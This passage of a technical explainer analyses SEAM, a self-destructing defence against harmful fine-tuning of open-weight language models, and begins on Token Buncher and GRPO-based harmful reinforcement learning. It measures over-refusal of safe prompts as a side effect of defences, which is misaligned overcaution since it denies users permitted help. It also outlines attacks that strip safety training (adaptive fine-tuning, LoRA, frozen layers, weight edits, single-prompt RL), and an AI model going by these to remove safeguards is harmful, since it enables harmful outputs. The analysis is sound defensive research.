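Wang and colleagues searched a grid of settings and chose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

### What each term does

The cosine term is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Its lowest possible value is −1, when the two gradients are exactly opposed. It doesn't depend on their lengths, which also affect the damage. By the first-order rule, a small attack step adds $-c\,\|g_b\|/\|g_a\|$ to the benign loss for each unit it takes off the harmful loss, where $c$ is the cosine. If the gradients have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.5, the benign loss rises by half a unit for each unit the harmful loss falls.

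If the benign loss rises by 0.5 for each point the harmful loss falls, an attacker who needs to lower the harmful loss only slightly does little damage to the model. SEAM's unlearning term raises the harmful loss before release, so the attacker has to lower it further. Bringing the harmful loss down to 1 raises the benign loss by 0.5 if the harmful loss starts at 2, and by 2 if it starts at 5. On their conference poster, Wang and colleagues describe this as lengthening the path to harmful recovery.

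The extra distance may protect the model less than this arithmetic suggests. Rosati and colleagues, who use the same kind of unlearning in RepNoise, argue that raising the loss also makes its gradient longer. If the harmful gradient were twice as long, the attacker would do half as much damage to the model per unit of progress and would cover the distance faster. In the CTRAP experiments, unlearning delayed the attacker only briefly.

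The refusal term is the ordinary training loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Wang and colleagues obtained the refusals by giving their 4,000 harmful prompts to GPT-4o. The unlearning term makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't specify what should replace them, so the refusal term trains the model to refuse instead. This also helps with models that had weak safety training.

Wang and colleagues call this the "utility preservation loss", although it is computed entirely on harmful prompts. They found that it preserved general ability better than training on ordinary answers did. They think it keeps the model's internal representation of harmful prompts stable by counteracting the unlearning term. Without it, the model's general ability fell to near chance before any attack.

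SEAM therefore uses its benign examples only to find the direction of $g_b$, and no part of the objective rewards good answers to them. The published objective has no loss term for ordinary tasks, although Zloczower and colleagues write that every defence in their survey, including SEAM, has one, because a model released without it would be useless. SEAM trains for only a single pass through 4,000 examples, which probably helps limit the damage to performance on ordinary tasks.

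### The logarithm and the layers

Plain gradient ascent can ruin a whole model, which is why Zhang and colleagues designed NPO. Wang and colleagues say that they apply a logarithm to prevent this, but their formula shows only the plain negative loss, whose logarithm would be undefined. Rosati and colleagues print a form that works, and *Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026), the public code for SEAM, builds on theirs. SEAM's unlearning term is therefore probably

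$$L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\ell_l(\theta)\right)$$

where $\ell_l$ is the harmful loss measured at layer $l$ of a network with $N$ layers.

If $\ell$ is the average inside the brackets, the gradient of $-\log \ell$ is $-\nabla\ell/\ell$, so the logarithm weakens the push as the harmful loss grows. At a loss of 2, the push is half as strong as in plain ascent, and at 20 it is a twentieth as strong. Raising the loss from 2 to 20 would improve a plain ascent term by 18, easily enough to outweigh the rest of the objective, but it improves the logarithmic term by only 2.3. The push never stops completely, so the refusal term is still needed to keep the model from breaking down.

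Averaging the loss over layers makes the ascent act on the whole depth of the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one feeds the output head, the matrix that turns internal activity into scores for the next token. Training could therefore raise the harmful loss by changing only the last few layers, which an attacker might quickly repair. To prevent this, Rosati and colleagues apply the output head to the activity at every layer and average the resulting losses.

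Plain gradient ascent, combined with ordinary training on harmless text, gave little protection. After an attack with 10,000 examples, the model's harmfulness was 0.70, compared with 0.74 for the undefended model. RepNoise did far better, but it also pushes internal activity towards noise, which SEAM doesn't do, so this comparison can't show how much the layers contribute.

### Where the Hessians come in

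The cosine term can strongly affect training even with a coefficient of 0.01, which lets it change the total loss by at most 0.02. Training updates depend on the term's slope, which can be very steep. Because the cosine is computed from two gradients, its own gradient depends on how those gradients change with the model's weights, which a Hessian describes.

Write $\bar g_a$ and $\bar g_b$ for the gradients scaled to length 1, and suppose the defender moves the weights by a small amount $d$. The harmful gradient changes by $H_a d$ and the benign gradient by $H_b d$, where $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the Hessians of the two losses. Stretching a gradient without turning it leaves the cosine unchanged, so only changes at right angles to the gradient count. The directions that matter are

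$$\delta_a = \bar g_b - c\,\bar g_a, \qquad \delta_b = \bar g_a - c\,\bar g_b$$

Here $\delta_a$ is what remains of the benign direction after subtracting the part that lies along the harmful one, and $\delta_b$ is the reverse. SafeGrad uses the same projection to remove a conflict between gradients. To first order, the cosine changes by

$$\Delta c \approx \frac{\delta_a\cdot(H_a d)}{\|g_a\|} + \frac{\delta_b\cdot(H_b d)}{\|g_b\|}$$

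A Hessian is symmetric, so $\delta_a\cdot(H_a d)$ equals $(H_a\delta_a)\cdot d$, and the same holds for the benign term. The gradient of the cosine is whatever multiplies $d$:

$$\nabla c = \frac{H_a\delta_a}{\|g_a\|} + \frac{H_b\delta_b}{\|g_b\|}$$

Wang and colleagues derive the same formula by applying the quotient rule to $c = (g_a\cdot g_b)/(\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|)$. Differentiating the numerator gives the terms with $H_a g_b + H_b g_a$, and differentiating the norms in the denominator gives the terms with the factor $c$.

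For a model with seven billion weights, each Hessian has about $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store.

### Replacing the Hessians with shifted gradients

The formula never needs a whole Hessian, only its product with one vector. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction of the vector, so a defender can measure it by moving the weights slightly and computing the gradient again:

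$$H_a\delta_a \approx \frac{g_a(\theta + \varepsilon\delta_a) - g_a(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The benign term works the same way, with $g_b$ and $\delta_b$. Substituting both into the formula for $\nabla c$ gives an estimate that needs four ordinary gradients, two at the current weights and two at shifted ones. Software can also compute these products exactly by differentiating twice, but this usually takes more memory.

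The estimate treats each Hessian as constant over the shift, which is never quite true. Wang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\frac{K_a}{\|g_a\|} + \frac{K_b}{\|g_b\|}\right) + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

where $K_a$ and $K_b$ limit how fast the two Hessians change near the current weights. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the main part of the bound. A short gradient loosens it, which could matter for a model that already does well on the benign data and so has little benign gradient left. Their proof also contains a tighter version, with the main part multiplied by $1-c^2$, so this error shrinks as the gradients become opposed.

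The bound assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The estimate divides any rounding error in the gradients by $\varepsilon$, which multiplies the error by a thousand at $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ and by a million at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. If the total error is roughly $\varepsilon + 10^{-6}/\varepsilon$, for example, it is smallest at $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, where it is 0.002. It rises to about 0.01 at $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$ and to about 1 at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$.

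In a model with billions of weights, rounding can also erase the shift itself. A shift of length 0.001, spread evenly over seven billion weights, moves each one by about $1.2\times10^{-8}$. In the usual 32-bit format, numbers near 0.02 are about $1.9\times10^{-9}$ apart, so the move is only about six times the gap for a weight of that size. A shift a thousand times smaller would mostly round to nothing. Real shifts are uneven, and some weights move much more than this.

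Wang and colleagues' tests fit this account. When they trained with the cosine term alone, an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, or of $10^{-2}$ or more, either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the self-destruction. They chose $10^{-3}$.

### An example with two weights

Take a model with only two weights, a harmful gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a benign gradient of $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their cosine is $1\times0.6 + 0\times0.8 = 0.6$, so at the moment harmful training improves the model's benign performance. The shift directions are

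$$\delta_a = (0.6, 0.8) - 0.6\,(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$$

$$\delta_b = (1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

Each has length 0.8 and lies at right angles to the gradient it is paired with.

The curvature also has to be specified. Let the harmful loss have curvature 1 along the first weight and 4 along the second, and let the benign loss have curvature 1 along both. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the defender shifts the weights by $(0, 0.0008)$ and finds that the harmful gradient is now $(1, 0.0032)$. The difference divided by $\varepsilon$ is $(0, 3.2)$. Shifting by $(0.00064, -0.00048)$ instead changes the benign gradient to $(0.60064, 0.79952)$, which gives $(0.64, -0.48)$. The sum of the two results is the gradient of the cosine:

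$$\nabla c = (0, 3.2) + (0.64, -0.48) = (0.64, 2.72)$$

A step of $-0.01$ times this vector changes the harmful gradient to about $(0.99, -0.11)$ and the benign one to about $(0.59, 0.77)$. Their cosine falls from 0.60 to 0.52, and repeating the procedure would lower it further.

The length of both shift directions is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so it depends only on the cosine:

| Cosine | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.96 | −1 |
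|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each shift direction | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0 |

If the benign gradient were $(-1, 0)$, for instance, $\delta_a$ would be $(-1, 0) + (1, 0) = (0, 0)$. The gradients would then be exactly opposed, so turning either one could only move the cosine away from $-1$, and the cosine term would stop changing the weights. For given curvature and gradient lengths, the term has its largest effect when the gradients are at right angles, which is close to how they usually start in large models. Near exact opposition, the effect shrinks but the rounding errors don't, so the estimate becomes relatively noisier.

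### One training step

SEAM trains for 500 steps with batches of eight examples. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw three batches: harmful prompts with compliant answers, harmful prompts with refusals, and ordinary prompts with good answers.
2. Compute the gradient of the unlearning term on the compliant answers and the gradient of the refusal term on the refusals.
3. Compute $g_a$ and $g_b$ at the current weights, and from them $c$, $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$.
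4. Shift the weights by $\varepsilon\delta_a$ and compute the harmful gradient again on the same harmful batch. Undo the shift.
5. Shift the weights by $\varepsilon\delta_b$ and compute the benign gradient again on the same benign batch. Undo this shift too.
6. Divide each difference by $\varepsilon$ and by the length of the original gradient, and add the two results to get the estimate of $\nabla c$.
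7. Add the unlearning gradient, $\alpha$ times the refusal gradient and $\beta$ times the estimate, and give the sum to the AdamW optimiser, which updates the weights at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$.

Reusing the same batches in steps 4 and 5 is essential. With fresh batches, the difference between the two gradients would mostly reflect the different examples, and dividing by 0.001 would make that noise a thousand times larger.

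Each step takes six gradient computations, or two without the cosine term. The training times Wang and colleagues report also differ by about a factor of three.

The algorithm in Wang and colleagues' conference version differs from this list. It shifts the weights along $\delta_b$ when recomputing the harmful gradient and along $\delta_a$ when recomputing the benign one, and it labels both gradients $g_a$. Their derivation and their formula for the estimate match the list above, pairing each gradient with its own shift direction.

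In the two-weight example, the swapped shifts give $(0.64, -1.92)$ for the harmful part and $(0, 0.8)$ for the benign part, a total of $(0.64, -1.12)$. Subtracting 0.01 times this vector from the weights raises the cosine from 0.60 to 0.63, so the swapped version makes the gradients less opposed. The printed algorithm probably contains a misprint that the code doesn't share, since the cosine fell sharply in Wang and colleagues' own training runs.

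### Opposition along the attacker's path

SEAM trains the model so that harmful and benign gradients oppose each other at the current weights, measured on the defender's own examples. This doesn't guarantee that they stay opposed throughout an attack, although Wang and colleagues write that SEAM makes harmful training "inevitably" degrade the model. Zloczower and colleagues, who call SEAM a coupling trap, point out that nothing enforces the link between harmful and benign training after release, but they did not include SEAM in their own tests.

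SEAM uses the shifted weights only to measure curvature, not to simulate an attack. The shift has a length of at most 0.001. If AdamW moves each of seven billion weights by a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, a single step has a length of about 4, which is thousands of times longer.

A second two-weight example shows how opposition can wear off. Suppose the released model has a harmful gradient of $(1, 2)$ and a benign gradient of $(1, -2)$. The harmful loss has curvature 0.1 along the first weight and 1 along the second, and the benign loss has curvature 0.1 along both. The attacker takes plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.5:

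| Harmful steps | Harmful gradient | Benign gradient | Cosine | Benign loss since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 2.00) | (1.00, −2.00) | −0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.95, 1.00) | (0.95, −2.10) | −0.38 | +1.56 |
| 2 | (0.90, 0.50) | (0.90, −2.15) | −0.11 | +2.19 |
| 3 | (0.86, 0.25) | (0.86, −2.18) | 0.09 | +2.33 |
| 4 | (0.81, 0.13) | (0.81, −2.19) | 0.20 | +2.24 |
| 18 | (0.40, 0.00) | (0.40, −2.20) | 0.18 | −0.01 |

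The gradients conflict only along the second weight, where the harmful loss is steep and the attacker soon finishes. The attacker then makes progress along the first weight, which also helps benign performance. After 18 steps, the attacker has made most of the possible progress on the harmful loss, and the benign loss has returned to its starting value. If the curvature were equal everywhere, the gradients would have stayed opposed. A real model might also break so badly in the first few steps that it never recovers, so only actual attacks can show how long the opposition lasts.

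The defender's data adds more uncertainty, because an attacker's harmful examples may move the weights in a somewhat different direction. Small batches also push the measured cosine toward zero. If each batch gradient contains random noise that is as large as its stable part and perpendicular to it, a true cosine of −0.8 appears as −0.4, but the average dot product, which determines the damage, stays the same.

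An attacker can also choose which weights to train. In the second example, training only the first weight lowers both losses from the first step, even though the cosine over both weights is −0.6. LoRA and frozen layers restrict training similarly, so gradients that oppose each other over all the weights may not do so over the part an attacker changes.

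## What the SEAM experiments found

In tests by Wang and colleagues, harmful training ruined SEAM models once it had moved the weights far enough. Weaker attacks mostly left a working model that still refused harmful requests.

### From refusals to collapse

For the default attack, Wang and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-2-7b on 1,000 harmful BeaverTails examples that they had not used to build the defence. With four examples per step, one pass takes 250 steps. They ran the attack at five learning rates, with 20 random seeds for each, and averaged the results:

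| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Capability, undefended (%) | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, SEAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended model's capability stays at about 50% throughout, which is good evidence that SEAM causes the collapse. The SDD experiments lacked this comparison.

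The SEAM model's capability falls slowly as the learning rate rises to $8\times10^{-5}$, then collapses, dropping by 13.5 points when the rate reaches $10^{-4}$. At the lower rates, SEAM behaves like a resistance defence with side effects, because the model keeps refusing but loses up to 12 points of capability. GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues used as a second judge, found harmful content in at most 2% of the SEAM model's answers at any learning rate, compared with 45% to 77% of the undefended model's.

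Results varied little between seeds: the standard deviation of the SEAM model's capability was at most 1.4 points. It's unclear whether each seed involved preparing a new SEAM model or only running a new attack on the same one.

Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks on models protected by six other methods, including TAR, Booster and RepNoise. At learning rates of $8\times10^{-5}$ and above, most of those models became much more harmful and kept nearly all their capability.

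### Which loss terms do the work

The researchers then removed each term of the objective in turn. Without the cosine term, attacks left the model's capability almost unchanged, so this term is what makes the model collapse. Without the unlearning term, the model still lost capability, but less of it. A second experiment varied $\beta$, the weight of the cosine term. Each pair of numbers gives harmfulness and then capability after an attack:

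| $\beta$ | Capability before attack (%) | Attack at $5\times10^{-5}$ | Attack at $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50.9 | 3.3 / 48.7 | 67.5 / 47.3 |
| 0.001 | 51.3 | 3.1 / 43.1 | 0.0 / 25.1 |
| 0.01 (default) | 50.9 | 3.1 / 42.7 | 0.2 / 25.8 |
| 0.1 | 48.4 | 4.3 / 42.6 | 1.5 / 24.2 |
| 1 | 46.1 | 3.0 / 42.3 | 0.0 / 25.5 |

The top row separates SEAM's two kinds of protection, resistance and collapse. With the cosine term almost switched off, the model still withstood the weaker attack, and with less damage than usual, so the unlearning and refusal terms can apparently provide resistance on their own. But they failed against the stronger attack, as resistance defences tend to, leaving the attacker with a working harmful model. With a larger $\beta$, the same attack made the model collapse. Raising $\beta$ to 1 brought no further benefit and lowered capability by almost five points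 before any attack.

The refusal term's weight, $\alpha$, mattered much less. Any value from 0.01 to 5 gave a capability of at least 48% before the attack and harmfulness of at most 3.5 afterwards. This is a little odd because Wang and colleagues report near-chance capability without the term. A hundredth of the default weight is apparently enough to prevent that, perhaps because AdamW rescales the updates.

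### What the gradient plots leave open

Wang and colleagues plotted the gradients from 100 harmful and 100 benign batches to show that SEAM had made the two groups oppose each other. They reduced the gradients to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The two groups overlap in the undefended model's plot, but in the SEAM model's plot they point in opposing directions, more than 90 degrees apart.

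The main plots cover a single weight matrix in one layer. An appendix shows similar results for four sets of weights from another layer. Together these weights are a small part of the model, and an attacker who trains every weight follows the gradient over the whole model.

The choice of axes is a bigger problem. The plots show the second and third components and omit the first because harmful and benign gradients differ strongly along it in every model, including the undefended one. So the gradients overlap in the undefended model's plot partly because the first component is missing. Wang and colleagues suggest that this overlap helps explain why benign fine-tuning weakens refusals, but the separation along the first component is evidence against this.

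An angle in such a plot can also differ greatly from the angle between the gradients themselves, because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of all the points. For example, a harmful gradient of $(10, 1)$ and a benign one of $(10, -1)$ point almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which point in opposite directions.

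The cosine curve from SEAM training is better evidence because it tracks the relevant quantity. The cosine fell sharply around step 250 and then levelled off. But the curve comes from the defender's own data, and neither it nor the plots show how the gradients change during an attack.

### Unfamiliar and mixed data

Wang and colleagues prepared one SEAM model with examples from seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and attacked it with examples from the other seven. The model still collapsed at the highest learning rate, but its capability declined more gradually. After the attack at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, its capability was 33.7%, compared with 25.8% in the default test. This is a fairly mild test of unfamiliar data because both halves share the same sources and style.

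The weakest attack in this test left the SEAM model with a harmfulness of 11.7 and a capability of 49.7%. The researchers count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its capability is above 30%, so this attack succeeded. It succeeded narrowly, since the undefended model reached a harmfulness of only 27.1 under the same attack and a SEAM model scores about 4 or 5 before any attack.

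The defender's choice of benign data seems to matter less. When Wang and colleagues replaced Alpaca with 4,000 mathematics problems from the MathQA dataset, the attack at $10^{-4}$ reduced capability to 26.3%, almost the same as before. Making the harmful gradient oppose the gradient from a narrow set of mathematics problems was enough for the attack to ruin performance on general knowledge and common sense.

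In another experiment, the attacker's data was a mixture of BeaverTails and ordinary Alpaca examples, and the learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$:

| Share of harmful data | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, SEAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 51.5 |
| 1% | 12.6 | 5.5 | 51.2 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 5.5 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 50.9 | 9.1 | 50.7 |
| 20% | 76.6 | 9.5 | 50.8 |

The model resists the attack without losing much capability. Its capability moves up and down by a point or two as the share of harmful data increases, and at 20% it is the same as before the attack. Wang and colleagues describe this as "graceful utility degradation" that grows with the share of harmful data, but their results don't show that trend.

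Opposed gradients could explain this resistance. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.6. With learning rate $\eta$, a step on data that is 20% harmful follows $0.2\,g_a + 0.8\,g_b$. To first order, it changes the benign loss by $-0.68\eta$ and the harmful loss by $+0.28\eta$, so the benign examples reduce harmful compliance more than the harmful examples increase it. If this is right, mixed data doesn't trigger the trap, and a customer with a few harmful examples in an otherwise innocent dataset would keep a working model. The experiment stops at 20%, so SEAM's behaviour between there and purely harmful data is unknown.

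### Results on newer models

Wang and colleagues repeated the default attack on four other models, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. They searched for the best learning rate for training the defence on each model. At attack learning rates of $5\times10^{-5}$ and above, every undefended model reached a harmfulness between 74 and 80. Pairs again give the SEAM model's harmfulness and then its capability.

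| Attack's learning rate | Qwen2.5-3b | Qwen2.5-7b | Llama3-3b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (capability only, undefended → SEAM) | 60.1 → 59.3 | 65.9 → 63.3 | 54.8 → 51.0 | 61.5 → 55.2 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 6.8 / 56.3 | 7.2 / 60.4 | 6.2 / 50.7 | 6.6 / 52.9 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 7.9 / 51.3 | 9.6 / 50.6 | 7.2 / 47.2 | 12.6 / 35.5 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 7.5 / 46.6 | 2.6 / 28.3 | 6.5 / 45.5 | 0.0 / 31.1 |
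| $10^{-4}$ | 52.5 / 25.7 | 0.1 / 22.4 | 17.5 / 40.4 | 16.0 / 26.6 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.0 / 25.3 | 0.0 / 22.9 | 0.0 / 25.7 | 0.0 / 26.0 |

The general pattern holds. All four models collapse at the highest rate, and harmfulness is nearly always far below that of the undefended versions. However, Llama3-3b at $10^{-4}$ (17.5 and 40.4%) and Llama3-8b at $5\times10^{-5}$ (12.6 and 35.5%) count as compromised under the researchers' rule. In the main text, Wang and colleagues write that none of their attacks compromised the model, referring to eleven attacks on Llama-2-7b. But they also describe the results on the other models as consistently strong, without mentioning the two compromised results.

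Qwen2.5-3b at $10^{-4}$ is harder to interpret. Its harmfulness score is 52.5 and its capability is close to chance, so under the rule it counts as a success for the defence. The classifier behind the harmfulness score tends to react to affirmative words, so it may be rating nonsense as harmful. The model may also still write readable harmful text even though it can no longer choose correctly between four options. Sample answers or GPT-4o's ratings would settle this, but Wang and colleagues give neither for this model.

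SEAM did much worse in an outside test on the larger Llama model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied several defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then fine-tuned each version on harmful data. A judge model rated 73.4% of the SEAM model's answers as harmful, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model and 50.4% for TAR. The paper doesn't report capability after this attack, but a collapse seems unlikely because the judge would rarely rate incoherent text as harmful.

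Differences in preparation could explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues tuned SEAM for this model, while Kuo and colleagues, in their main experiments, trained it on another dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, for four times as many steps. If SEAM works only after careful tuning against the attacks the defender expects, that is a serious limitation, because the defender can't retune it after release.

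### Longer training and adaptive attacks

In the second two-weight example of the previous section, the damage wore off as the attack went on. Wang and colleagues tested a similar case by attacking Llama-2-7b at much lower learning rates for up to 50,000 steps, 200 times the default number. These runs are particularly useful because Zloczower and colleagues left SEAM out of their study of continued training.

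The results line up well with a simple measure, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Under AdamW, this product is a rough guide to how far the weights can travel. The table combines the long runs with the default ones:

| Learning rate | Steps | Product | Harmfulness | Capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 2,500 | 0.0025 | 6.3 | 45.5 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 250 | 0.005 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
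| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 250 | 0.0125 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 2,500 | 0.0125 | 9.7 | 40.5 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 12,500 | 0.0125 | 9.9 | 39.2 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 250 | 0.02 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 250 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 250 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 12,500 | 0.0625 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 50,000 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

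Every run with a product of 0.02 or less left the model working, and every run at 0.025 or more destroyed it. Three runs with a product of 0.0125 ended within four points of one another in capability, although their learning rates differed by a factor of fifty. An attacker therefore doesn't avoid the collapse by training longer at a very small learning rate, and in the longest runs the model never recovered. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that harmful fine-tuning keeps damaging the model even when its weights have moved far from the released ones.

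The slow runs did reach a higher harmfulness before the collapse. At a product of 0.0125, their harmfulness was nearly 10, about three times that of the fast run, with only slightly more damage. Both fall just short of the threshold for a compromised model, though Wang and colleagues give no particular justification for that threshold.

LoRA attacks with 10,000 harmful examples never made the model collapse. Harmfulness ended between 5.1 and 8.6, and capability between 43.6% and 48.6%, with more damage when the attacker trained more parts of the network. It is hard to judge the strength of the defence from these figures, because Wang and colleagues don't report what the same LoRA attacks do to an undefended model. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and they used rates no higher than $10^{-4}$.

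They also tried several attacks designed with SEAM in mind, all on Llama-2-7b:

- An attacker who tried to undo the opposition between the gradients damaged the model more than the ordinary attack did. At $5\times10^{-5}$, capability fell to 35.5% and harmfulness reached only 8.2.
- Adding random noise to the harmful gradient made almost no difference.
- When the attacker also trained to preserve ordinary performance, harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and capability from 42.7% to 44.6%. Harmfulness never fell as the attacker put more weight on this goal, and the test stopped at a fairly low weight.
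- Leaving the middle layers untrained reduced the damage. At $10^{-4}$ the model kept a capability of 37.3%, and its harmfulness was 6.4.

None of these attacks crossed the researchers' threshold. The last one lacks a proper comparison, because the undefended model's figures come from the ordinary attack, which trains every layer. Restricting which layers are trained may weaken the attack even on an undefended model.

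A weight edit that uses no gradient training removed refusals from the SEAM model almost as reliably as from the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues report similar results.

### Attempts to restore a collapsed model

With CTRAP, it was unclear whether the collapse destroyed the model's abilities or only hid them by making it output the word "error". Wang and colleagues tested this for SEAM by further training a Llama-2-7b that had collapsed to a capability of 24.5%, using 10,000 examples for 50 epochs. Its capability rose only to 25.5% with benign data, 24.9% with harmful data and 25.8% with an even mixture, compared with 51.6% for the original model. Harmfulness stayed at 0.1 or below.

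If the abilities had only been superficially suppressed, this much ordinary training would probably have restored some of them. The result is consistent with the attack having erased most of what the model learned in pretraining, since 10,000 examples are far too few to teach general knowledge from scratch. However, the researchers tried only one learning rate on one collapsed model, and they print no answers from the restored versions. A model could relearn fluent English and still score at chance on multiple-choice questions.

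Wang and colleagues estimate that these attempts took 50 times as much compute as the attack. Their own settings suggest about 500 times, because 50 passes through 10,000 examples come to 500,000, compared with 1,000 in the attack. They also speculate that a full repair might take as much compute as training from scratch.

### Side effects before any attack

Wang and colleagues measured only small side effects on Llama-2-7b. SEAM lowered the model's capability score from 51.6% to 50.8%. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks worked about as well as on the undefended model, with accuracies of 94.4% on film reviews (94.0% undefended), 89.7% on news topics (90.0%) and 17.3% on GSM8K (18.8%). Training on questions about medicine, law and politics, or mathematics and logic, gave results within 1.5 points of the undefended model's.

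The SEAM paper doesn't give the learning rate for these tasks. The only benign run with a stated rate is the Alpaca run in the mixed-data experiment, which used $5\times10^{-5}$, and harmful training at that rate doesn't cause a collapse either. So it is uncertain whether a SEAM model would survive ordinary fine-tuning at $10^{-4}$, the rate at which harmful training destroys it.

The newer models' scores fell more than Llama-2-7b's did. Llama3-8b fell from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack. Kuo and colleagues found a similar drop on MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 68.0% to 63.0%. Their SEAM model also refused 2.6% of harmless Alpaca instructions, up from 0.1%.

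SEAM's refusal term could easily make a model too cautious, so Wang and colleagues tested for this on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes safe questions with alarming wording. The undefended Llama-2-7b wrongly refused 24% of the safe prompts, and the SEAM version refused 16%. After both models had trained on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts, the rates fell to 14% and 8%.

Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, found much larger side effects. They used SEAM as a point of comparison for their own defence against harmful reinforcement learning, an attack that SEAM did little to stop. They applied it with default settings to two Qwen2.5 models and to Ministral-8B, a model from the French company Mistral. Each cell compares the undefended model with the SEAM version, before any attack:

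| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | Safe XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.0 → 66.4 | 44.9 → 37.3 | 90.8 → 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 → 36.4 | 57.2 → 47.1 | 98.4 → 59.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 73.0 → 41.4 | 42.6 → 24.3 | 96.8 → 17.6 |

A Ministral model that answers fewer than one in five safe prompts would be of little use. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2.6 points of capability, but Feng and colleagues report that it lost 53 points on school mathematics.

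Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each group measured. Wang and colleagues based their capability score on short multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to write out several steps of reasoning. They also tested the model on GSM8K, but only after fine-tuning it on that dataset, which could have repaired earlier damage. On XSTest, they started from a Llama model that was already very cautious, so SEAM had less room to make it worse.

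Tuning may explain some of the rest. Researchers who propose a rival method have less reason to search for SEAM's best settings, and Feng and colleagues prepared it with their own set of 10,000 harmful examples, while Wang and colleagues used 4,000. But a developer applying SEAM to a new model would start from much the same position as Feng and colleagues. They should at least test the model's long written answers and its responses to harmless questions that sound dangerous, because the average of four multiple-choice tests can miss serious damage to both.

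Preparing a model with SEAM takes about three times as long as the same training without the cosine term (135.7 against 43.7; the table has no units). That is slightly longer than TAR (126.2) and shorter than RepNoise (161.9). The developer has to prepare the model only once.

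## Token Buncher and harmful reinforcement learning

CTRAP, SEAM and the other defences described so far are designed for attackers who train a model on examples of harmful answers. An attacker can instead let the model write its own answers and reward the harmful ones. Token Buncher is a defence against this kind of attack. Feng and colleagues presented a revised version at the security conference CCS in November 2026.

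### Learning from rewards alone

Harmful reinforcement learning requires only prompts and a reward model that scores answers by how harmful they are, whereas supervised harmful training requires a harmful answer for every prompt. At each step the model samples several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Harmful reinforcement learning takes very little data. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 64 harmful prompts, and *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removed the safeguards of 15 models with a single training prompt, largely without loss of general ability. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to estimate what a malicious user could get out of gpt-oss.

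Most of these attacks use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Suppose the model samples eight answers, one harmful and seven refusals, and the reward is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the harmful answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal gets −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule for yes-or-no rewards. With $n^+$ rewarded answers and $n^-$ unrewarded ones, each rewarded answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, which is large when rewarded answers are rare.

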